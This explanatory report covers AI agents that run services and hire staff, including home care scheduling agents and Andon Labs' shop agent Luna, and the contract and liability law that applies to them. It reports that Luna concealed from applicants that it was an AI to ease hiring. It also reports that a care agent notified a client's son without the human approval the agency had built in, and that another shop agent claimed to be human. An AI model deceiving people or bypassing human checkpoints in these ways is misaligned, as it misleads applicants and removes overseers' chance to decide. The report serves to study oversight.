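# AI agents that run businesses and hire people: liability and oversight

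## What it means for an AI agent to run a service

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions itself. A chatbot asked to help with hiring only drafts an advertisement, while an agent can also post it, phone the applicants, send one of them an offer and pay her first week's wages. Some businesses now give agents this kind of work with little or no human review. The software has no money and no legal standing, so anyone harmed by its work has to find a company or a person to hold liable.

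There is no settled definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the research and finds that computer scientists have used the term in disparate ways since the 1970s. The leading developers also define it differently. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. The phrase "on your behalf" matters most for liability because it implies that the agent acts for somebody.

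Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote a working test for the 30 widely used agents they catalogued in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, rather than choosing among the definitions. To qualify, a system had to cope with vague instructions, pursue a broad objective through at least three tool uses of its own choosing, make consequential decisions without constant input from a user, and have write access to a computer, meaning that it could change things as well as read them. Write access raises legal questions because, as Staufer and colleagues point out, an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot usually does harm only when a person acts on its output. They use words like "choose" as shorthand for what a program computes, without implying that it has a mind, and that is the sensible way to read such words in this field.

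### How an agent does a job

An agent that runs a business function needs a goal, a model and tools. The goal is usually an instruction in ordinary language, such as "fill tomorrow's vacant shifts". The model, usually a large language model, takes in the situation and produces the next step. The tools are functions that the model can call, such as email, a phone line, a payment card, an account on a job board or the company's scheduling database.

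An agent's tools limit what it can do to people. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment in which a version of Claude ran a small office shop, the agent could search the web, but its email tool could not send real email, and the firm Andon Labs played the wholesaler. Andon Labs later gave its own office agent a computer with full internet access, a phone and a camera. According to *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, that agent hired a man to assemble a gym.

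A model does not by itself remember anything from one task to the next, so the surrounding software stores notes and feeds them back in. For example, the company Phoebe sells home care agencies scheduling agents that build a profile of every caregiver and client from past conversations.

A loop connects these parts. The agent observes, decides, acts, and then observes the result. Anthropic's *How Zingage automates care coordination for 400+ home care agencies with Claude* describes one night's work by an agent from Zingage, a New York company that builds on Anthropic's model. At 1:45 a.m. a caregiver called her agency to say she could not make her morning shift. The voice agent recognized her, confirmed which shift she meant, and passed the details on. The system looked up what the patient needed, identified possible replacements, texted 23 caregivers, and phoned the qualified ones. Each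 answer was a new observation that led to a new decision. At 3:36 a.m. someone accepted, and the agent entered the assignment in the schedule, where the staff learned of it when they came to work.

Nothing in that loop requires a person. A person comes into it only where somebody has designed a place to stop and ask.

### Three degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own levels for driving. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels, named after the role left to the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Liability depends on whether a human had a real chance to catch the mistake, and three degrees of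 autonomy are enough to assess that.

At the lowest degree of autonomy, the agent recommends and a person decides. Home Care Atlas' *For Home Care Agencies* describes this arrangement for recruitment, where the software flags promising applicants and the agency's team makes the offer.

At the next level of autonomy, the agent acts unless someone stops it. It may announce its plan and go ahead if no one objects, or it may handle routine cases alone and refer difficult ones to a person. Phoebe's customers specify when the agent can decide for itself and when it must ask for approval.

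At the highest degree, the agent acts without anyone checking. There may well be a record of what it did, but no one reads it before the action takes effect or soon afterward. Even the top level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* includes an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch, but these have no effect if the observer isn't paying attention.

An agent's degree of autonomy depends on how each customer configures and uses the product. AlayaCare's *AlayaFlow*, a platform of agents for home care, lets each customer choose whether agents "draft suggestions or execute automatically", so two agencies with the same software can be at opposite ends of the scale. For systems that ask for approval, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open problem. If a manager approves sixty offers a day without opening one, the agent has the highest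 degree of autonomy in practice, even though it is set to ask for approval.

### The parties and the accountability gap

A business agent involves five kinds of people and companies. The developer makes the AI model or the agent product, which may come from different companies, as with Anthropic and Zingage. The deployer is the business that uses the agent and in whose name it acts. The worker receives instructions or wages through the agent. The customer buys or receives the service. An outsider is anyone else the agent deals with or affects, such as a rejected applicant, a supplier or a client's son. Outsiders often have no way to tell whether they are dealing with an AI. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI.

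One company can be both developer and deployer. Cera, a large British home care provider, developed a recruitment agent and uses it on its own applicants. When Cera licenses the agent to another employer, that employer is the deployer.

An accountability gap exists when a harmed person cannot find who is answerable, cannot prove the case, or cannot collect the money. Philosophers discussed an earlier version of this idea. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing the conduct of agents, credits Matthias with observing that learning systems open a gap between a harm and anyone accountable for it. Later writers divided that gap into four, concerning culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Those distinctions are mostly about blame, while an injured person has the more practical problem of winning a claim and collecting enough to live on.

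An AI agent cannot be held responsible for the service it runs. *No One to Blame* (2026) notes that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators hold the deployer responsible rather than the model's vendor, but the practitioners quoted there doubt that a deployer can have people monitor every agent and every decision.

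Proving what happened is a separate difficulty. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports the worry of Jordi Weinstock, a senior advisor at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that one agent may distribute a task across thousands of others, leaving no human able to easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Proof can be difficult even with a single agent, because the likely defendant is the organization that deploys it, and *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) observes that this organization also decides what evidence to retain.

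A judgment against a company with no assets or insurance is worth very little, even when the fault is clear. This is true whether a person or an AI agent runs the company.

One respectable view is that responsibility for AI agents is an ordinary problem. We hold the people and firms behind autopilots and medical devices responsible, rather than the devices themselves, and could do the same here. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* grants that this answer is important and often necessary, but argues that liability works only after the fact unless the prospect of it shapes the controls and records before the agent acts. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues reach a compatible position from medieval English animal law. In the scheme that Farrar describes, a risky system with an identifiable owner resembles a dangerous dog, which the law regulated through its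 owner, and only a dangerous system that nobody controls resembles a wolf. An agent that a home care company has bought and switched on clearly has an owner, so any gap in liability seems more likely to come from a lack of proof or money than from a lack of anyone to hold responsible.

### What home care firms have automated

Home care is help at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and meals, mostly for older and disabled people. It involves many phone calls and last-minute changes, which makes it attractive to companies that sell AI agents. Nearly all the figures below come from those companies or their customers. The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026) looked at uses of AI across 40 responsibilities of workers and agencies and found very few rigorous independent evaluations.

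Cera announced in January 2026 that it was introducing almost 1,000 agents across a workforce of 10,000. Digital Health's *Cera launches AI agents to automate home care* (2026) describes three kinds. One organizes last-minute cover and halves the time staff spend on calls and administration, another condenses clinical data into summaries for supervisors, and a third telephones employees whom an algorithm has marked as likely to leave. Pilots were running at sites across the UK. Cera also receives around 500,000 job applications a year, and its recruitment agent, Ami, conducts the first interviews. According to Williams, in *Cera launches AI recruitment agent Ami*, Ami telephones applicants within seconds, rates them out of 100 on matters from attitude to experience, and books those it finds suitable for a second interview with a human recruiter. Applicants must still get past a human to be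 hired, but Ami's rating may settle most applications in practice, since a person it does not pass on may never reach a recruiter.

Automation has gone further in scheduling. In October 2025, AlayaCare released an agent for filling vacant visits to early adopters (AlayaCare, 2025). When a caregiver cancels, the agent finds qualified replacements, sends them offers, and refers the visit to staff if nobody accepts. By March 2026, in its *Vacant Visit Scheduling Agent Webinar* (2026), the company described an agent that also assigns the visit and informs the client, and said that more than 70% of disruptions were resolved without human intervention. The slides propose that agencies hand over ordinary cancellations first, then nights and urgent gaps, and complex shifts last. Phoebe, which is live in more than 800 offices, gives a benchmark of 75% of shifts filled in under 15 minutes with no human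 involvement.

These scheduling agents choose mainly among caregivers the agency has already taken on. Somebody has presumably checked those people before, which limits the damage a bad choice can do. The agents still have to use judgment, though. In one case Anthropic describes, a client called for help when the office was closed, and Zingage's agent found a caregiver for an extra night shift, committing the agency to twelve billable hours. The owner learned of the shift, which none of her staff had booked, when she arrived in the morning.

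Another Zingage case is more troubling. On a Saturday night in January 2025, a client fell at home, and an ambulance crew examined her and cleared her. According to Zingage's *AI That Coordinates Care Through Resolution*, she refused to go to the hospital and asked that her son not be told. The agent tried the on-call administrator, who did not respond. It then notified the son and arranged a wellness check. The whole incident took 56 minutes, and no administrator intervened. Many experienced coordinators would also have called the son. But the agency had provided for a human decision, and an agent meant to act under supervision acted without it.

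Some of the larger claims about AI agents are weaker than they first appear. Zingage advertises an 82% cut in after-hours costs at one agency, Sunny Days. But in Zingage's *How Sunny Days Eliminated After-hours Burnout and Cut Costs 82%*, the agency's chief executive says the "agents" on the night line "are real people who happen to have incredible AI tools". Zingage is franker when recruiting than when selling. Its *Careers* page tells engineers that the software layer needed to run agents dependably in a regulated industry "does not exist yet", and lists reliance on out-of-date records and unverifiable claims as problems to solve.

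As of December 2026, there is no documented caregiver service that runs without human staff. Phoebe's *Building the self-driving agency* (2026) sets out a plan for AI agents to run agencies "end-to-end". A start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator sells AI interviewers and interview coordinators to home care agencies, but none of the firms above describes an agent that makes the final hiring decision. An agent has done so outside home care, at the San Francisco shop Andon Market, where it hired two people and manages them. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports, however, that Andon Labs formally employs and pays them.

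### The care case

The care case is fictional. It combines steps that firms have so far automated separately, and adds the decision to hire, which home care companies still appear to leave to people.

A home care company receives a request for an aide for an 82-year-old with dementia, and its AI agent accepts it. The agent screens 40 applicants and interviews 8 of them by phone. It orders a background check on one applicant, gets a clean result, hires her at $22 an hour and sends her to the client's home. But the result belongs to another person with the same name. The aide has a record of abuse, and the client is injured.

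A tired clerk could have made the same mistake with the two names, but the clerk could testify about what was on the screen and why the report looked right. Here the only record of that moment is whatever the software stored, and the company decided what it would store. The aide, the company, the agent's developer, and perhaps the firm that supplied the report could all be held liable for the injury. The aide is the easiest to identify and probably the least able to pay, since a full-time year at $22 an hour comes to about $45,800 before tax. No employee of the company had spoken to her or read her file before the injury, and the client, who saw more of her than anyone else did, has dementia and may not be able to describe what happened.

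## What happened when agents ran shops and managed staff

Home care firms still appear to leave hiring decisions to people, so the evidence on agents as employers comes from elsewhere, mostly from Andon Labs, the start-up whose office agent hired a man to assemble a gym. The company lets AI agents run real businesses to study how they fail. Its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. By the end of July, an agent there had hired and managed staff and recommended dismissing one of them.

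### The shop and its budget

Andon Labs took a three-year lease on Union Street and told Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to open a shop there and run it at a profit. The lab gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company payment card and internet access. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, and customers order by talking to Luna on a wired telephone.

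Accounts differ on how much of this the agent does alone. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, replied to a commenter on the forum Hacker News who had asked for logs separating human decisions from the AI's. According to the post, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly "without human input", and turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The Next Web judged that every consequential decision has followed a human prompt. That judgment fits the dismissal well but the hiring poorly, because the lab seems to have left the hiring to the agent.

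Some of the local press doubts that the shop is a serious business. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it "beyond as a marketing tool" for the start-up, Andon Labs. The company gains from the attention and controls most of the information about the shop. But much of what it has published is unflattering to its own agent, which makes those parts easier to believe.

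The store has made sales but no profit. After five months its bank balance had fallen by almost $39,000 to $61,186, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in TIME. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks lenient management and poor commercial judgment may both have contributed. Some of the money presumably went on stock and fittings, so the fall is weak evidence of the agent's ability.

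John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at the hospital Beth Israel Deaconess, tried to buy something at the shop in June. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not take cash, card, PayPal or Venmo because only the software had the authority to complete a sale. The Next Web reports that the pair then spent roughly two weeks on email, dealing with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and that their two mugs arrived broken. Under the same arrangement in home care, an aide at a client's home would be unable to change the care plan until the agent answered.

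### How the agent hired

Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, citing their lack of retail experience. A human shop manager might well have done the same. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, and a part-time employee told the news site Pirate Wires that he was one of three people the agent had hired, so the two reports may be consistent.

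Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse people and put off good candidates before they had read about the role. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of the lab's launch announcement, also describes Luna withholding the fact when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring. No one appears to have told it to conceal anything, but the lab had given it a store to open, and not disclosing that it was an AI made hiring easier. Some places require employers to disclose an AI interviewer, and an agent with a business goal and no instructions about disclosure may break such a rule. The later section on hiring and dismissal covers these rules.

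The magazine SUCCESS reports that Luna set wages $2 an hour lower for the women it hired than for the man. About three employees are too few to establish a pattern, and experience or duties might explain the gap. But an employer that had to justify the difference would be relying on reasons that software had produced.

The agent also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the storefront in San Francisco. The Next Web guesses that the agent made the mistake in a location menu on the review site Yelp, where Afghanistan is near the top of the alphabetical list. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, and OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classes the attempt as a malfunction with potential for harm. Nobody was harmed, because the painter was too far away to do the job, which exposed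 the error without anyone having to check for it. Most hiring errors have no such safeguard. In the care case, for example, the wrong person lives close enough to start work.

### Managing people

The day after the opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. An agent can't recall a schedule that has dropped out of its stored notes.

The agent also reviewed security camera footage, found an employee checking a phone during a slow hour, and updated the staff handbook. SUCCESS describes this as one of the stranger things about the shop. The OECD's record counts surveillance of workers as a direct harm to their rights. Human managers use cameras too, but few have time to review footage of an uneventful hour.

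In most other respects the agent was lenient. The Japanese site TechFeed, summarizing an article in The Decoder, gives combined figures for Luna and Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. The two agents approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Staff in San Francisco recalled Luna telling them not to worry too much about being late, 凤凰网 reports.

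The agent may have been strict about phones and lax about lateness for the same reason. It could spot a phone in a single camera image, but to recognize habitual lateness it had to add up late arrivals over several weeks and compare the total with a rule. According to TechFeed, the lab's own explanation is that current agents follow direct instructions but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting unprompted.

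Workers disagreed about what it was like to have an AI manager. The part-time employee told Pirate Wires, "It's the easiest job I've ever had," and described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity". Other workers called the experience "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*.

### The dismissal

In August 2026, TIME reported that an AI had dismissed an employee (Perrigo, 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*), and other outlets repeated the story. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The dismissal took place in July, and fuller accounts show that people intervened at each turning point.

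Luna had written an employee handbook six days before it began hiring. The handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal for further lateness. The worker was punctual only six times, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift. A manager following the handbook would probably have issued a formal warning then. On one day the worker was alone on shift and opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that the worker also bought food for personal use on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

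Luna formally recorded 6 of the 17 late arrivals and said nothing about the other 11. According to 凤凰网, Petersson explained that the agent has a limited working memory and the handbook had dropped out of it. The handbook still existed, but nothing had prompted the agent to look for it.

Andon Labs eventually stepped in. Its staff asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. The agent found the handbook and proposed a warning. Staff replied that the worker had already had several formal conversations, including written warnings. Luna then reviewed the whole history, listed the lateness, misuse of the card, ignored instructions and general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. It offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. Lab staff reviewed the dismissal recommendation and carried it out.

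Reports differ on who gave the earlier warnings. The Next Web says Luna gave months of progressive warnings and extra training, and *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) also says the agent gave repeated warnings. 凤凰网 reports that members of the lab's team had spoken to the worker in person. If that is right, Luna's first proposal was more reasonable than it looks. The people who gave the warnings had apparently left them out of the only records Luna could consult, and an agent that knows of no previous warning should start with one.

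The lab's wording may also have influenced the agent's decision. A manager who asks whether somebody is "still a good fit" usually has an answer in mind, and language models tend to agree with the person addressing them. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, the agent agreed to the dismissal only after further prompting.

"AI fires worker" is a poor description of this case, because the lab's staff noticed the problem, raised it, supplied the decisive fact and had the power to refuse. Still, the agent's recommendation was more than a formality. Petersson told reporters that the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, and that he did not think it was. This suggests the reviewers checked whether they could defend the decision, rather than deciding afresh whether the worker should go. If so, the agent's opinion determined the outcome,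 within wide limits.

The OECD's monitor has a separate entry for the dismissal, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026). According to its summary, which is AI-generated, people were involved in the final decision. The entry classifies the event as an incident because the store lost money, not because the worker was harmed, which matters to anyone using such databases to count harm to workers.

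Petersson rejected the idea that an AI would be a more ruthless employer, and told reporters that a human manager would likely have dismissed the worker far earlier. He is probably right about this worker, who kept the job after several warnings and more than a dozen late arrivals. But the leniency made work harder for colleagues if they had to cover for someone who was late three times out of four.

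### Seven models, one worker and one applicant

To test whether Luna's recommendation was peculiar to one model on one day, Andon Labs replayed the same scenario with seven AI models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four of the seven recommended dismissal every time and that the more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and Andon Labs did not explain why.

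After a user on X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not fire anyone, the lab tested that model too. It chose to fire in 20% of runs. Critics had earlier faulted GPT-4o for agreeing too readily with users. The result is consistent with that criticism but doesn't establish the cause.

Three runs per model are too few to rank the models reliably. A model that recommended dismissal half the time would still recommend it in all three runs one time in eight. Among seven such models, about one would do so by chance. Four models did, which is harder to explain by chance, so the finding that several models lean toward dismissal on these facts is fairly reliable. GPT-5.6 Terra's three refusals could easily come from a model that sometimes recommends dismissal.

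Even with that reservation, the comparison suggests that a business that switches to another model may change its policy on dismissals without anyone deciding to. Andon Market may have switched models itself, since The Next Web reports that Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed reports Claude Opus 4.8. An upgrade between April and July would explain the difference.

The replays also leave out the step that had gone wrong in the shop, which was noticing over 23 shifts that dismissal needed to be considered. Each model received a situation in which somebody had already raised the question.

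The hiring results are more worrying. While looking for a replacement after the dismissal, Luna considered an applicant with several warning signs, including frequent job changes. The agent interpreted these as breadth of experience and recommended hiring the applicant. All 21 replays, across every model tested, produced the same recommendation.

Andon Labs then reminded the models how the dismissed worker had behaved, and in 18 of the 21 replays the recommendation changed to checking references before hiring. In the real shop, Luna could not reach any of the applicant's references. It still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and recommended hiring again, as the models did in 17 of 21 replays. The applicant was not hired because the lab required at least one confirmed reference, and none was confirmed.

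These figures all concern one applicant, so they do not measure how often agents hire unsuitable people. They do show that the agents treated an unanswered call as a completed reference check, even though they could state the purpose of the check when prompted. A reference check protects people only if an applicant who fails it cannot be hired.

The care case can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the company's policy requires two references. The agent phones both of the aide's former employers, reaches neither, notes the attempts, and makes the offer because the background report is clean. The agent's file looks complete, but the report is about another woman and so omits the abuse, which either employer might have described.

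### The Stockholm café, Project Vend and RentAHuman

The lab's café in Stockholm has a lead agent that works rather like a chief executive, with other agents under it for procurement, customer messages and logistics. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the vacancy, screened résumés, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers on its own. The café is therefore a second example of an agent hiring staff, alongside Andon Market, although the same lab designed both businesses.

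Mona's conduct toward staff has been more odd than harsh. The newsletter betteconnects, which treats the café mostly as comedy, describes Mona buying four first aid kits and messaging employees outside working hours. Sweden has stronger conventions against after-hours messages than the United States, but an agent that runs around the clock may not follow them unless someone builds in a limit.

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, the agent, Claudius, lost money. Anthropic's staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. For the second phase, the team supplied a newer model, a customer database, inventory tools and payment links, and expanded the trial to sites in London, New York and San Francisco. The Next Web reported that revenue rose and few weeks ended in a loss. Because the model and the tools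 changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

Although the agent had become better at trading, Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and imposters. An agent that believes an imposter may lose a little money in a snack shop, but in home care, wrongly believing that an applicant is the person described in a document can put the client in danger.

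RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, offers a looser arrangement in which agents post tasks and people do them for pay. When Reece Rogers tried it for Wired that February, he earned nothing. One task, delivering flowers to Anthropic, turned out to be publicity for an AI start-up, whose order an agent had passed on. The number of people who sign up to such a site does not show how many jobs are completed, and the label "hired by an AI" can hide an ordinary client. A worker hurt on such a job would first have to find out who that client was.

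### An experiment with an employer behind it

Andon Labs, rather than Luna, legally employs everyone who works at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The company says it wants nobody's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgment alone. This arrangement protects the staff, but it also limits what researchers can learn from the trial. The workers can take a problem to a human employer, the employer has a reputation to defend, and researchers are looking for mistakes that might go unnoticed if an agent made them at an ordinary company.

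Two shops, a café and some vending machines are also too few to show how often agents make bad hires or dismiss people unfairly. Andon Labs was involved in all of these trials and chooses which logs to publish. The trials are better evidence that particular failures can happen. An agent can lose track of its own rules, hide that it is an AI to help it recruit, and approve a candidate without reaching their references. For a company deciding whether to let an agent hire, one well-documented example of each failure is enough to justify a safeguard.

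Even specialists cannot read everything their agents do. Andon Labs, whose whole business is observing agents, had agents selling from vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the network was small enough for people to monitor almost every customer interaction, but that manual monitoring became unsustainable once the company counted the messages between agents, their reasoning and their use of tools. The company then set other AI agents to watch the first ones.

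At Andon Market, Luna once approved a schedule with someone working seven days in a row. California law can require premium pay for the seventh day, and TechFeed notes that Andon Labs, as the employer, would bear the legal risk. A care agency that bought an agent to employ fewer managers would bear the same risk, and would have fewer people to notice such a schedule.

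## When an agent's promise binds the business

Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, offered people jobs after a single phone call, apparently without asking anyone at Andon Labs. An offer like that can bind the business. Whether a contract exists depends mostly on what each side communicated to the other, so a company usually can't escape an agreement by showing that none of its staff knew about it. The difficult cases are those where the software offers something the company never meant to offer.

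### Contracts that nobody read

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance, and lawyers once worried that a computer could make neither because it has no intentions. Nearly all American states have addressed this by adopting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent if she freely does something that she knows, or has reason to know, will complete the deal, and tapping "accept" on a job offer is enough. The Illinois General Assembly's *Automated transaction*, that state's version of section 14, follows the uniform wording.

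According to the drafters' commentary, the intention that the machine lacks comes from how people program and use it. Section 9 treats an electronic record as a person's own if it was her act, and her acts include those of her software. In one of the drafters' examples, a computer orders goods based on stock figures, and the purchase order is the owner's just as if an employee had typed it.

For an automated message to make a contract, both sides must have agreed to deal electronically, although courts can infer that agreement from their behavior. Section 14 of the Act leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law, so an offer too vague to enforce on paper is also too vague in an agent's email. Phone calls that leave no recording may fall outside the Act, but ordinary law enforces most spoken agreements.

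The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a comparable text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own. Article 7 attributes a system's action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even when the outcome was unexpected. The factors for identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A home care company that rents an agent from a vendor would count as the user, even if it doesn't know how the model works. It keeps any claim it has against the vendor, but it cannot send the aide or the family to the vendor instead.

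### Why the law treats software as a tool

The word "agent" is misleading here. In American law, agency is a relationship in which two persons agree that one, the agent, may act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under her control. Both must be legal persons, which includes companies but not programs. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that judges often follow, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other faulty tool.

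The law firm McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) retells an illustration from the Restatement in which an owner trains his dog to go into town carrying a pack and fetch beer, and the shopkeeper bills him. When the dog starts making trips without being sent, the owner has to pay for that beer too, even though neither a dog nor a program can be a legal agent.

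*AI Agents are not ready* gives further reasons to keep AI out of the legal category of agent. It argues that an AI agent has no single principal, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what it does. It adds that the software cannot fulfill the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that a human agent owes, and that the threat of liability does not deter it. These are good reasons for a business to be careful about what it delegates, but they matter less to someone with a job offer, who only needs to know whether the business must honor it.

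Whether a human agent's promise binds the business depends on the agent's authority. Actual authority is the power the principal has given the agent, either in words or by implication from the job. Apparent authority, which Commonwealth lawyers call ostensible authority, arises when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has the power. An agent cannot create it merely by claiming it. Suppose a company tells its hiring manager never to pay more than $22 an hour, and she offers an applicant $32. She has no actual authority to make that offer. But the company gave her the title, the office and the task of making offers, and the applicant knew nothing of the limit, so the company would probably have to pay the $32.

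Outsiders mostly keep this protection even when the law does not treat software as an agent. An applicant who deals with a human manager must show that the company made the offer look authorized. If the offer comes from a tool, it is already the company's own act, so she does not have to show this. She does lose a possible second defendant, because a manager who wrongly claims authority can be personally liable to the applicant, though that claim is rarely worth much against someone on a salary.

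An outsider cannot hold a business to an offer that she knew was a mistake. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a small British business whose chatbot reportedly gave a customer an 80% discount after he had spent an hour persuading it. He placed an order worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled it. The story rests on a social media post, but it is a useful test. Under the theory of apparent authority, the customer can enforce the discount only if he reasonably believed that the business let its chatbot take 80% off. If the law treats the chatbot as only a tool, the business will argue that he knew the discount was a mistake. Under either theory, the hour he spent persuading the chatbot is the best evidence against him.

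Digital credentials may change what counts as an appearance of authority. Some engineers want agents to carry credentials that show other companies what the agents are allowed to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether a credential that overstates an agent's powers would create ostensible authority. It probably should if the company issued the credential and meant outsiders to rely on it. The same doctrine would probably apply to the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a new type of entity, run by an AI agent, that a Delaware draft bill would create. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, expects the doctrine to hold an AIC to its agent's promises to outsiders who could not have known of an internal limit on the agent's powers.

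### Chatbot promises in court

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt visited the airline's website the same day. According to the chatbot's answer, a traveler could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction within a week, without success. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

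Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a claim that later accounts often attribute to the airline itself. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

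Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, rather than ruling that the chatbot had made a contract. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages covered the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, so the result was much the same as if the promise had been binding. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so a better-prepared airline might have done better. A small claims decision also does not bind other courts.

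A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. A user had asked an AI app about university admissions, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the app repeated the claim, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for about a tenth of that sum, according to Sixth Tone. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reports the court's view that AI is not a legal subject, cannot act as anyone's agent or representative, and cannot declare its provider's intentions.

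Both decisions start from the premise that software has no legal standing of its own. The British Columbia decision treated the chatbot's statement as the airline's, while in Hangzhou the app's promise was treated as nobody's. A court that calls software a tool must therefore still decide whose act the output was. The facts explain much of the difference. Air Canada had put its chatbot on the website to answer customers' questions, and fares are an obvious subject for them. Sixth Tone reports that the Chinese developer had not authorized its app to express the company's intentions, and few people would expect an app to offer compensation for its own mistakes. A company whose agent makes job offers every day is much closer to Air Canada's position.

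In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered AI shopping agents under computer-access law, but it did not rule on whether their purchases were valid contracts. Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm that advises retailers, concludes that claims under computer-access law will be harder to win when an agent works through the customer's own account and device. Retailers can still enforce their website terms and bring contract or tort claims, so a business whose agent shops online may face a dispute over terms that no employee has read.

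### Who can undo a mistake

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a business's electronic agent. Suppose a caregiver means to accept 2 shifts but types 12. She can withdraw if the system gave her no chance, such as a confirmation screen, to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly tell the business and return anything she received by mistake, and she must not have used or benefited from it. The business cannot remove this right in its terms.

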